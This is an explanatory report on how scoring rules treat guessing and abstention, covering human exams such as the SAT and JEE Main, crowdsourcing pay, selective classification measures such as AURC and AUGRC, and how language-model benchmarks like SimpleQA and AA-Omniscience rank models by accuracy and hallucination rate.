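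However, the confidence cut-off can be lower than the target accuracy, because safer answers offset riskier ones. Suppose the worked test allows errors in at most 5% of answers. A test-taker can answer all 20 of the 99% questions and 16 of the 90% questions, with an expected 1.8 errors in 36 answers, or 5%. A designer who set a 95% confidence threshold to meet the 5% limit would lose those 16 answers.

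### Averaging over thresholds

A scorer who can't settle on one threshold can ask for a probability instead. Suppose the test-taker gives an answer and states a probability *r* that it is right. The scorer then applies every threshold from 0 to 1, counting the reply as an answer at thresholds below *r* and as a blank at those above. On Terven and colleagues' scale, a correct answer earns 1 − *t* at each threshold where it counts, and a wrong one loses *t*. Averaged over all thresholds with equal weight, the reply scores

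- *r* − *r*²/2 if the answer is right;
- −*r*²/2 if it is wrong.

In both cases this is half of (*o* − Brier score), where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once the test-taker has chosen an answer, the stated probability can't change *o*, so they do best by reporting their true belief, which minimises the expected Brier score.

The extra term matters when comparing test-takers. Someone who gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has a perfect Brier score and no calibration error. With the extra term, they get zero, the same as someone who leaves every question blank.

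If the three test-takers give an honest probability with each answer, the guesser gets 27.8 points, the honest abstainer 26.0 and the cherry-picker 9.8. Guessing is harmless in this scheme because the guesser gives each weak answer only a 30% chance of being right. Skipping never helps, because a blank is scored as an answer with a 0% chance of being right. A missing forecast of an event has no such natural default probability.

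In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of scores at single thresholds. These rules, including the Brier score, differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) explain the weights in terms of the decisions people make with a forecast. A city might cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. In their simple model, a forecast error causes the city a loss only if it leads to the wrong decision at that threshold. Other users have other thresholds, and a proper score combines all their losses. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score uses weights proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so the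 99% threshold counts about 25 times as much as the 50% one.

These weights can affect which forecaster ranks first. Loveday and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology compared its official next-day thunderstorm forecasts with the automated ones that its meteorologists start from. The official forecasts were at least as good for most thresholds, but worse for users whose thresholds for acting are between 22% and 29%. Meteorologists had regularly capped their forecasts just below 30% to match a separate outlook that described storms as "possible". When two forecasters each do better at some thresholds, the choice of proper scoring rule determines which one scores better overall.

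A scorer who asks for a probability has to choose how much weight to give each threshold, instead of choosing a single threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over the rest. Some researchers choose weights to suit a particular use. For example, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a rule that puts most of its weight on thresholds below one half, to target AI agents that predict success and then fail. Equal weights are a reasonable default when the scorer knows little about the users, and they are easier to defend than a single arbitrary threshold.

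A probability isn't always a practical substitute for a decision, though. Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer may be safer than labelling it. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and testing models at several thresholds. They argue that a single model can then be the best at every threshold, provided that it adjusts its answers to the one stated. Whether models do this has to be tested by experiment.

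### Double or nothing

Many scoring rules are proper. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for a further condition that would narrow the choice. They studied crowdsourcing, in which businesses pay people small sums online to label images or transcribe speech. Workers paid for each completed item have a reason to guess. To check the work, the employer mixes in "gold standard" questions with known answers, which the workers can't distinguish from the rest.

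In Shah and Zhou's scheme, the payment starts small and changes with each gold-standard question. A correct answer multiplies it by 1/*t*, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer sets it to zero. With a threshold *t* of 50%, three gold-standard questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

An answer with probability *p* of being right multiplies the expected payment by *p*/*t*. This exceeds 1 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the threshold is the same as in an exam that adds up points. The argument assumes that workers judge each question independently and want the highest expected pay. Shah and Zhou defend the second assumption by arguing that workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out.

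Shah and Zhou add a "no free lunch" condition, which requires that a worker who attempts at least one gold-standard question and gets all those attempts wrong receive the minimum payment. They prove that double or nothing is the only scheme that meets this condition and always makes it best for workers to answer when their confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below.

The result is surprising because the condition concerns only workers with no correct answers, while the scheme cancels the payment after a single error. The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly *t*. Such a worker must expect the same from answering as from skipping, whatever happened on the other questions:

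*t* × (pay if right) + (1 − *t*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose the minimum payment is zero and a worker has got one question wrong and skipped the rest. The no-free-lunch condition sets their pay at zero. If they then answer one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero, and the worker earns nothing even if the second answer is correct. Repeating the step for the remaining questions shows that one error always means zero pay. For a worker with no errors, the "pay if wrong" term disappears, so each correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/*t*.

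Shah and Zhou compare this with an additive scheme that, like the exam with credit for blanks, gives a fixed amount for a correct answer, *t* times that amount for a skip and nothing for an error. With the same 80-cent maximum and two options per question, a worker who answers at random expects 40 cents from the additive scheme and 10 cents from double or nothing. A worker who skips everything gets the same amounts. Shah and Zhou show that the employer can't reduce the payment for skipping everything to zero, because a scheme that pays the minimum for this gives workers who know nothing no reason to skip.

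They tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, with 35 workers for each payment method. Workers paid under the scheme made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who could not skip questions and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. The cost was similar or lower in most tasks. On the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes among 3 to 11 workers were also usually more accurate under the scheme, often with half the errors or fewer.

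The comparison introduced a skip button and a new payment rule together, so the button alone may account for much of the improvement. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They don't expect moderate changes in the amounts offered to alter the results much, because workers encountered the scheme only briefly and for little money.

Double-or-nothing scoring works better for a few hidden checks than for a long exam. If it applied to all 100 questions of the worked test, the honest abstainer would have about a 1% chance of finishing without an error and would otherwise get nothing.

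## What penalties for wrong answers did in human exams

Exam boards have deducted marks for wrong answers for decades, so there is a long record of how people respond to such penalties. The usual method is formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. The fraction is normally 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options per question, so that a blind guess is worth nothing on average. Robert Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching module for people who design exams, gives the accompanying instructions for candidates, who should leave a question blank if their answer would be a sheer guess among all the options but should otherwise guess when unsure.

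The SAT, a US college admissions test, used formula scoring until 2016. Each question had five options, and test-takers lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. When the College Board announced the redesigned test, it promised "rights-only scoring", another name for binary grading. The Associated Press (2014) described the old deduction as an extra penalty that discouraged guessing, although a random guess did not lower the score on average.

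India's JEE Main, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, still deducts marks for wrong answers. Careers360's *JEE Main 2027 Marking Scheme Explained by NTA* (2026) lists 4 marks for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one in the 2027 exam. According to NDTV, the 2026 scheme also applied the deduction to questions with a numerical answer.

| Exam | Right | Blank | Wrong | Chance of being right at which answering breaks even | Chance that a blind guess is right |
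|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT until 2016 | 1 | 0 | −¼ | 20% | 20% |
| SAT since 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| JEE Main, multiple choice | 4 | 0 | −1 | 20% | 25% |
| JEE Main, numerical | 4 | 0 | −1 | 20% | Close to 0% |

The JEE deduction is too small to cancel the gain from blind guessing among four options, since each guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. Jagran Josh's *JEE Main 2027 Exam Pattern for Paper 1 and 2* (2026) lists 60 multiple-choice questions in the main paper, so a candidate who guessed at all of them would expect 15 of the 300 marks. The same deduction does discourage blind guesses on the 15 numerical questions.

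Now that the SAT has dropped its penalty for wrong answers, candidates who run out of time have to stop reading and fill in the remaining answers at random, or they will score lower on average than those who do. To fix this, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests in *a better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) that each blank be credited with the average score of a random guess, which would give candidates the expected score of guessing without the luck. One of his readers points out that the American Mathematics Competitions already give credit for blanks, with 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for an error. A blind guess among five options earns 1.2 points on average, so leaving a blank is better.

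### The case against penalties

Formula scoring works as intended if candidates can judge their chances and want the highest expected score. In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) doubted that real candidates meet these conditions. A candidate who meets them never raises their expected score by leaving a blank, so the blanks that lower expected scores come from people who dislike risk or underrate what they know.

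Suppose two candidates know the same things. On 30 questions with four options each, both can rule out two options but have no idea which of the other two is right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, guessing on such a question gains a third of a point on average. The bolder candidate answers all 30 and expects to score 10 points more than the cautious one, who leaves them blank, so the score depends on temperament as well as knowledge.

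Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that examiners should count only right answers. This rule discourages blanks, so scores depend less on candidates' motives or on how well they judge their own uncertainty.

### The reply: less luck in the scores

Scores that count right answers depend partly on luck. Someone who guesses blindly at 40 four-option questions gets 10 right on average, with a standard deviation of almost 3. Leaving the questions blank removes this source of error.

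A penalty for wrong answers reduces the role of luck only if candidates leave blanks. When everyone answers every question, a formula score simply rescales the number of right answers, so it ranks candidates in the same order. But blanks also make the score unfair to cautious candidates, so an examiner has to weigh that unfairness against the reduction in luck.

Espinosa and Gardeazabal made this comparison by simulation in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*. They started from item response theory, which models a candidate's chance of getting a question right from their ability and the question's difficulty, and added a decision about whether to answer. The best penalty was relatively high. Penalties put risk-averse candidates at a disadvantage, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error the penalties prevented. The result also held when candidates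 had partial knowledge, when risk aversion was related to knowledge and when the exam had a pass mark.

A heavier penalty can be fair to cautious people. In the example above, raising the deduction to a full point makes each 50–50 question worth zero on average, so the cautious candidate no longer loses anything by skipping it. A heavier penalty always reduces the points someone can expect to lose by skipping a given question, but it may also lead people to skip more questions.

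The simulation addresses only part of the objection, because its candidates choose optimally given their knowledge and attitude to risk, while Budescu and Bar-Hillel were also worried about people who misjudge their chances. Modellers disagree on the size of the penalty, and *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers using similar models have sometimes reached opposite conclusions. The economist Alexis Direr adds in *How to score a multiple choice test?* that blanks also introduce measurement error. A blank looks the same whether the candidate knew nothing or had narrowed the answer down to two options.

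### Do cautious candidates lose marks?

A change in Dutch medical schools made it possible to check whether students know something about the questions they leave blank. Students sit a progress test four times a year that covers what a doctor should know at the end of the course, so first-year students meet many questions they can't yet answer. Until 2022, each of the 200 questions had a question-mark option that scored zero, and wrong answers lost marks. The schools then moved to a computer test that adapts its difficulty to the student and has no question-mark option.

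*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both the old test and the new one. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more blanks did better on the new one. In the first year, leaving one standard deviation more blanks was associated with a result 0.47 standard deviations higher. This figure fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth year, as one would expect if students learn when answering is likely to raise their score. The paper also cites an earlier Dutch study by Ravesloot and colleagues, in which use of the question mark accounted for 8% of the variance in formula scores.

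This is fairly direct evidence that the old scores understated what the cautious students knew. It isn't conclusive, because most students took the two tests in different academic years, and those who leave more blanks might also be more diligent and learn more between tests. The pattern also varied between groups, and in one fifth-year group it was reversed.

### Penalties and the gap between men and women

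Most of the field research compares men with women. The best-known study, Coffman and Klinowski's *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020), compared results before and after Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Under the penalty, women skipped many more questions than men. Removing it reduced this gap, and also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

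The study is useful because it observed real candidates with university places at stake. However, the rule changed for everyone at once, so anything else that affected men's and women's results differently in those years could have contributed to the finding.

The penalty also can't explain the whole gap in Chile. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compared twins of different sexes who applied to university between 2015 and 2020, after the penalty was removed. Men's lead in mathematics was still larger on the entrance exam than on a national test with no consequences for the student. Attitudes to competition, self-confidence and time pressure could all contribute, and the study could not separate their effects.

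Katherine Baldiga, who later published the Chilean study under the name Coffman, had isolated the effect of the penalty in a laboratory experiment, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014). She gave participants practice questions from SAT history tests and varied the penalty for wrong answers. When there was no penalty, everybody answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the test was presented as an SAT, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although both groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse.

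Iriberri and Rey-Biel found a larger role for risk aversion in a field experiment with about 10,000 mathematics tests. In one part of the test a blank scored the same as an error, and in the other it earned some credit. Female participants left more blanks than male participants in both parts. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations without the credit and grew by 0.14 with it. The credit widened the gap in scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, but this lowered female participants by about 10 places in the ranking. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a gender-neutral rule must score blanks and errors alike. Even this may not remove the gap in blanks, since female participants skipped more questions in the part where a wrong guess scored the same as a blank.

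Other studies find that penalties do little or no harm to women's scores. For *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone gave more than 500 microeconomics students at a Spanish university a final exam and randomised which questions carried a penalty. Women outscored men on both sets of questions, and by more on those with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently but did not get lower scores overall. In data from Turkey's university entrance exam, Akyol, Key and Krishna found that women and high-ability candidates were significantly more risk-averse, but that the effect on scores was small. They see this as a reason to keep penalties.

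These results are easier to reconcile if we consider skipped questions and lost marks separately. Under formula scoring, candidates lose almost no marks on average by skipping questions they would have answered nearly at random, so women can leave many more blanks than men and still lose few marks. The loss becomes serious when candidates skip questions they have substantial partial knowledge of, which may be why the effect in Chile was concentrated among strong candidates.

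A study of Spain's 2019 exam for medical residents seems to support the opposite conclusion. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) argue that women who answered more questions because of a rule change would probably not be the top scorers. But strong candidates who leave many blanks drop out of the top group as a result, so looking only at top scorers misses them.

Risk aversion may also be too simple an explanation for why women skip more questions. Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, found that women in Turkey skipped more than men only in the quantitative track, whereas general caution should have led them to skip more in every subject. Within that track the gap was larger in mathematics and on hard questions, and in literature it was reversed. Candidates' assessments of their own ability explained part of the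 pattern. People may therefore misjudge their chances differently across subjects, and a single adjustment for caution would not correct that.

### Confidence-based marking

Examiners can also keep penalties but let students choose how much to risk. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes confidence-based marking at University College London. Students answer each question and mark one of three levels of certainty. Higher levels earn more for a right answer and lose more for a wrong one.

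| Level of certainty | Right | Wrong | Expected mark if 60% sure | If 75% sure | If 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.75 | 2.10 |

Level 1 has the highest expected mark when a student's confidence is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. A student with probability *p* of being right expects *p* marks at level 1 and 4*p* − 2 at level 2, which are equal when *p* is two thirds. Since a level 1 answer can't lose marks, students have no reason to leave a blank, and they express doubt by choosing a low level instead.

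Gardner-Medwin analysed 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. To see how reliable the marks were, he split each exam into odd and even questions and compared students' scores on the two halves. The correlation between halves was 0.86 when he used confidence-based marks and 0.81 when he counted right answers. In the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who passes, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.43.

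Higher reliability alone doesn't show that the marks measure knowledge better. Boldness is probably a fairly stable trait, so it could make a student's two half-scores agree. But confidence-based marks on one half predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers on the first half did (0.829 against 0.814), so the certainty levels carried some extra information about knowledge.

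Most students also judged their certainty well. At each level, their share of right answers usually fell within the range for which that level was the best choice. When it didn't, Gardner-Medwin raised the score to what the student would have got by choosing the best level. The increase averaged 1.2%, but it exceeded 2% on 18% of papers because of underconfidence and on 3.1% of papers because of overconfidence.

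The reliability figures include these increases, so they describe a scheme that adjusts for students' misjudgments of themselves. The students had also practised self-assessment and received detailed feedback on trial exams, so people new to such a scheme may do worse. The penalties themselves may help. *Threat of punishment makes us better judges of our own knowledge* (Jarrett, 2015) reports research in which people judged their knowledge more accurately when errors carried large penalties. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes decision analysis exams that ask for still more detail, with students giving a probability for every option.

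### Conditions for a penalty to work

A penalty gives the right incentive only to test-takers who know their own chances of being right and try to maximise their expected score. Practice with feedback can help people judge their chances, as it did at University College London, but it doesn't make them neutral towards risk. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal, in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, show that an error penalty and the matching credit for blanks create the same incentives only for people who are neutral towards risk, so presenting the penalty as a credit may change how other people answer.

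Designers who use penalties for other test-takers need to check both conditions again, because those test-takers may make the opposite errors. The students in these studies mostly answered too few questions or claimed too little certainty, whereas language models often answer when they should abstain.

The purpose of the test also affects whether it matters that a score reflects more than knowledge. A university choosing applicants may want to measure only knowledge, in which case the marks a candidate loses through caution make the score less accurate. A hospital also needs doctors who recognise when they are unsure, so it has a reason to let self-judgement count.

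## Comparing systems that answer different shares of the questions

A version of the exam problem arises with classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. In selective classification, the program can decline the cases in which it has the least confidence. A hospital might have it label the clear skin scans and send the rest to a dermatologist. The same program could handle nearly all the scans or only half of them, depending on how much confidence the hospital requires, and its error rate would differ a lot as a result. To compare it with a rival, the hospital has to separate differences in the programs' ability from differences in how often they answer.

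### Risk-coverage curves

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a selective classifier as having three parts. One part chooses a label, another gives that label a confidence score, and a threshold sets the lowest score the system accepts. The selective risk is the share of accepted labels that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but it also lowers coverage.

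A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between the error rate and the share of questions answered at every confidence threshold. To draw one, a tester collects an answer and a confidence score for every case, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works out the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on.

The three test-takers from the worked example all lie on one curve.

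| | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picker | 20% | 1% |
| Honest abstainer | 60% | 7% |
| Guesser | 100% | 32.2% |

The guesser and the honest abstainer know the same things and would rank the questions in the same order of confidence, so they differ only in how many they answer. If the guesser withdrew the 40 least confident answers, the two would have the same coverage and risk. Someone who knew more would have a lower risk-coverage curve. Someone who knew the same but couldn't tell which answers were doubtful would have a flat curve, because dropping answers at random leaves the expected error rate at 32.2%.

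Classifiers usually produce a label even for the cases they decline, so a tester can draw the whole risk-coverage curve. A person who leaves questions blank, or a language model that replies "I don't know", gives only one point on the curve. One point from each system is sometimes enough to compare them. If one system answers more questions than another and also has a lower selective risk, it would still have the lower risk after dropping answers at random until their coverage matched. But if the system with higher coverage also has the higher risk, the two may know exactly the same things and differ only because one guesses where the other abstains.

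### Choosing where to stop

Anyone using a selective classifier has to choose an operating point on its curve. They can set a penalty for declining a case, as in Chow's rule, or a ceiling on the selective risk, or a floor on coverage. A regulator who will accept at most one wrong label in 20 would set a ceiling on the risk. If a clinic's specialists have time for only 30% of the scans, the classifier must label the other 70%, so the clinic would set a floor on coverage.

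Franc and colleagues proved that in all three cases the best strategy is to answer the questions on which confidence is above some cut-off and abstain on the rest. On the worked test, the cut-off differs among the three cases.

| Rule | Questions answered | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point off for each error | 60 | 4.2 | 7% |
| Selective risk of at most 10% | 63 | 6.3 | 10% |
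| Coverage of at least 70% | 70 | 11.2 | 16% |

In the second and third rows, the test-taker answers only some of the 40 hardest questions, although all 40 look equally doubtful. Franc and colleagues propose choosing among such borderline cases at random. Here the test-taker would answer each hard question with a probability of 7.5% under the ceiling and 25% under the floor. Exact ties are rare when confidence scores vary smoothly, so most systems never need this step.

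Under the 10% ceiling, the test-taker also answers three questions with only a 30% chance of being right, because the easier answers leave room under the limit. Whether to answer a question therefore depends on the other questions in the test when there is a ceiling or a floor, whereas with a fixed penalty for a wrong answer it depends only on that question. If the examiner added 20 more very easy questions, a 5% ceiling would allow answers to 32 of the forty 90% questions instead of 16, although those questions would be no easier. A ceiling or a floor works best for a steady stream of similar cases, such as one hospital's scans, and is a poor basis for comparing results from tests with different mixes of questions.

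### The area under the curve

Researchers who develop a general method don't know which operating point its users will choose, so they often average over all of them. The usual measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over every coverage from zero to 100%. A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the target coverage at random.

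On the worked test, all three test-takers have the same curve, so the area is about 0.109 for each. Neither guessing nor cherry-picking can improve it.

Traub and colleagues object to averaging the selective risk along the curve because its denominator changes from point to point. If the most confident of 100 answers is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at the first point, 50% at the second and 33% at the third, even if the other 99 answers are correct. They still accept the selective risk as the right number for a patient whose scan the program has already labelled, since that patient wants to know how often accepted labels are wrong.

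Their alternative, the generalised risk, divides the number of accepted wrong answers by the number of all cases, including those the system declined. It equals coverage multiplied by selective risk. It is 0.2% for the cherry-picker, 4.2% for the honest abstainer and 32.2% for the guesser. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average of this risk over all coverage levels.

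The two areas differ in how much one error adds. With *N* answers sorted by confidence, an error in position *k* adds

- (1/*N*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*N*) to the AURC;
- (*N* − *k* + 1)/*N*² to the AUGRC.

For 100 answers, this gives the following amounts.

| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 10th | 0.0236 | 0.0091 |
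| 50th | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100th (least confident) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Both measures penalise confident errors more than doubtful ones. But an error in first place adds as much to the AURC as seven errors in about 50th place, compared with two for the AUGRC. Moving an error down one place always lowers the AUGRC by the same amount, while moving it from first to second place lowers the AURC 50 times as much as moving it from 50th to 51st.

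The AURC's heavy weight on confident errors can put a worse system ahead of a better one. This is a problem even if, as a defender of the AURC could argue, those errors deserve a heavy weight because nobody checks them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1st and 20th | 9th, 10th and 11th |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 47% |
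| AURC (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.083 |

System A makes fewer errors and is slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its AURC is much worse because of one confident error. Traub and colleagues give a similar example and argue that a sound measure should always improve when either accuracy or the ordering of answers improves and the other stays the same.

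The AUGRC meets this condition. If *A* is accuracy at full coverage and *R* is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, then

AUGRC = (1 − *R*) × *A* × (1 − *A*) + ½(1 − *A*)²

Raising either *A* or *R* lowers the result. The worked test gives about 0.082. With the same answers, random confidence scores would give 0.161, and scores that rank every wrong answer below every correct one would give 0.052. *R* alone would be a poor measure of a selective classifier, because a system that got half its answers wrong could have a perfect *R* by giving all its errors lower confidence than its correct answers.

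#### How much the choice matters in practice

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence scores on six image datasets. On five of them, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed which three methods ranked highest. To check that this wasn't due to the particular test images drawn, they redrew each test set 500 times and ranked the methods each time. The rankings were stable under each measure, so the differences came mainly from the measures.

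In one reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one method had both higher accuracy and a better ordering of its answers than another, but a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and just four very confident ones had a large effect on its AURC. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. A measure that gives these cases the most weight may therefore reflect the quality of the dataset's labels as much as the quality of the classifier.

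The changed rankings show that the choice of measure affects which method looks best, but not that the AUGRC picks the better one. That conclusion depends on accepting the conditions that Traub and colleagues set for a good measure. The condition that better accuracy or better ordering should never worsen the score is hard to dispute. Giving every coverage equal weight is easier to question, since few users would run a system that answers 2% of cases. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over a narrower range when users know that some levels of coverage or risk don't matter to them.

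Both areas also ignore calibration. A system that gives its surest answer 99% confidence and its worst guess 97% may rank its answers perfectly and still be unable to set a sensible threshold for abstaining. Traub and colleagues leave calibration out on purpose, and object to the Brier score as a measure of selective classification because it mixes calibration with ranking. That is reasonable when an engineer will set the threshold using test data, but when a language model decides for itself whether to answer, the tester also needs to know how well calibrated it is.

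#### Estimating the areas

Testers estimate both areas from a limited number of cases, and chance affects the AURC more. In a test with 1,000 questions, one mislabelled question ranked first by confidence adds about 0.0075 to the AURC and 0.001 to the AUGRC.

Ties in confidence are another source of error. On the worked test, 40 answers have the same 90% confidence, and about four of them are wrong. Sorting the wrong answers to the front of the group instead of the back raises the AUGRC by about 0.014, more than a sixth of its total, even though both orders fit the stated confidence equally well. A tester should average over the possible orders, especially when a system gives its confidence in round numbers.

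Franc and colleagues devised a loss (a quantity that training tries to reduce) that closely approximates the AURC, so developers can use it to train a system to have a low AURC. In their experiments, confidence scores trained with this loss consistently beat common alternatives. The loss probably also weights the most confident errors heavily, as the AURC does.

Average ranks can also mislead. In a few comparisons by Traub and colleagues, one method was significantly better in the statistical test than the method ranked next to it but had a worse average rank, because its position varied more between samples. They advise against choosing a single best method from the ranking alone.

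### SimpleQA's F-score

Public leaderboards for factual knowledge rarely have a confidence score for every question, so they have to summarise a single operating point, and their formula determines which point scores best.

SimpleQA's F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, simplifies to

F = 2 × accuracy ÷ (1 + coverage)

To see when a guess pays, suppose a test-taker has answered *M* of *N* questions and got *R* of them right, so that F = 2*R*/(*N* + *M*). One more answer, with probability *p* of being right, changes the expected score to 2(*R* + *p*)/(*N* + *M* + 1). This is higher than before when

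*p* > *R*/(*N* + *M*) = F/2

The confidence threshold is therefore half of the test-taker's own F-score.

| | F-score | Answering one more question pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.678 | 33.9% |
| Honest abstainer | 0.698 | 34.9% |
| Cherry-picker | 0.330 | 16.5% |

The honest abstainer scores higher than the guesser only because answers to the hard questions have a 30% chance of being right, slightly below the abstainer's threshold of 34.9%. If that chance were 40%, the guesser would score higher, with 0.718 for answering everything.

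The threshold can't exceed 50%, because F can't exceed 1. It is lowest for the weakest test-takers, who are probably unsure most often. A model with an F-score of 0.7 has a threshold of 35%, equivalent to an error penalty of about 0.54, while a model with an F-score of 0.2 has a threshold of 10% and a penalty of about 0.11. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, telling GPT-5-mini to guess lowered its F-score only from 0.234 to 0.220, even though the model made well over three times as many errors.

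The F-score is still an improvement on either kind of accuracy alone. But its penalty for errors depends on each model's own results rather than being set in advance, so two models on the same leaderboard face different incentives.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The main score in *AA-Omniscience* applies the same penalty for wrong answers to every model. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and unanswered questions neither add nor subtract points. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that answers no questions gets zero.

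This score has an error penalty of 1, so the threshold is 50%, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher than that. A guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average, and skipping a question with a 90% chance of being answered correctly gives up 0.8 points on average.

The separate hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, puts the three test-takers in a different order.

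| | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 35.6 | 100% |
| Honest abstainer | 51.6 | 9.5% |
| Cherry-picker | 19.6 | 0.2% |

The cherry-picker does far better on hallucination rate alone. An extra answer can never lower this rate, because a wrong answer adds an error and a right one shrinks the denominator without changing the number of errors. If the honest abstainer correctly answered 20 of the questions it had skipped, its hallucination rate would rise from 9.5% to 17.4%.

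The hallucination rate is useful for measuring how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't give the right answer. Readers often mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong or the share of all questions answered wrongly. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure appears to come from dividing the model's 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is about 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

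### The standings in 2026

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

GPT-5.5 is an example of how much a model's rank can depend on the measure. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026), it had the highest accuracy on the test, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It ranked third on right minus wrong answers, though it scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

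In October the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it, so the two halves of the next table aren't comparable. The company publishes accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score, which is its current name for right minus wrong. The rest of a model's row can be calculated from any two of these, apart from rounding.

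| | Right | Wrong | Blank or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original version, April 2026** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| **Version 1.1, late 2026** | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
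| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

The Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). Carbon had the highest net score then, but Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Fable answers only about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 57%, compared with Carbon's 11%, partly because it answers so many questions correctly that few remain in the rate's denominator.

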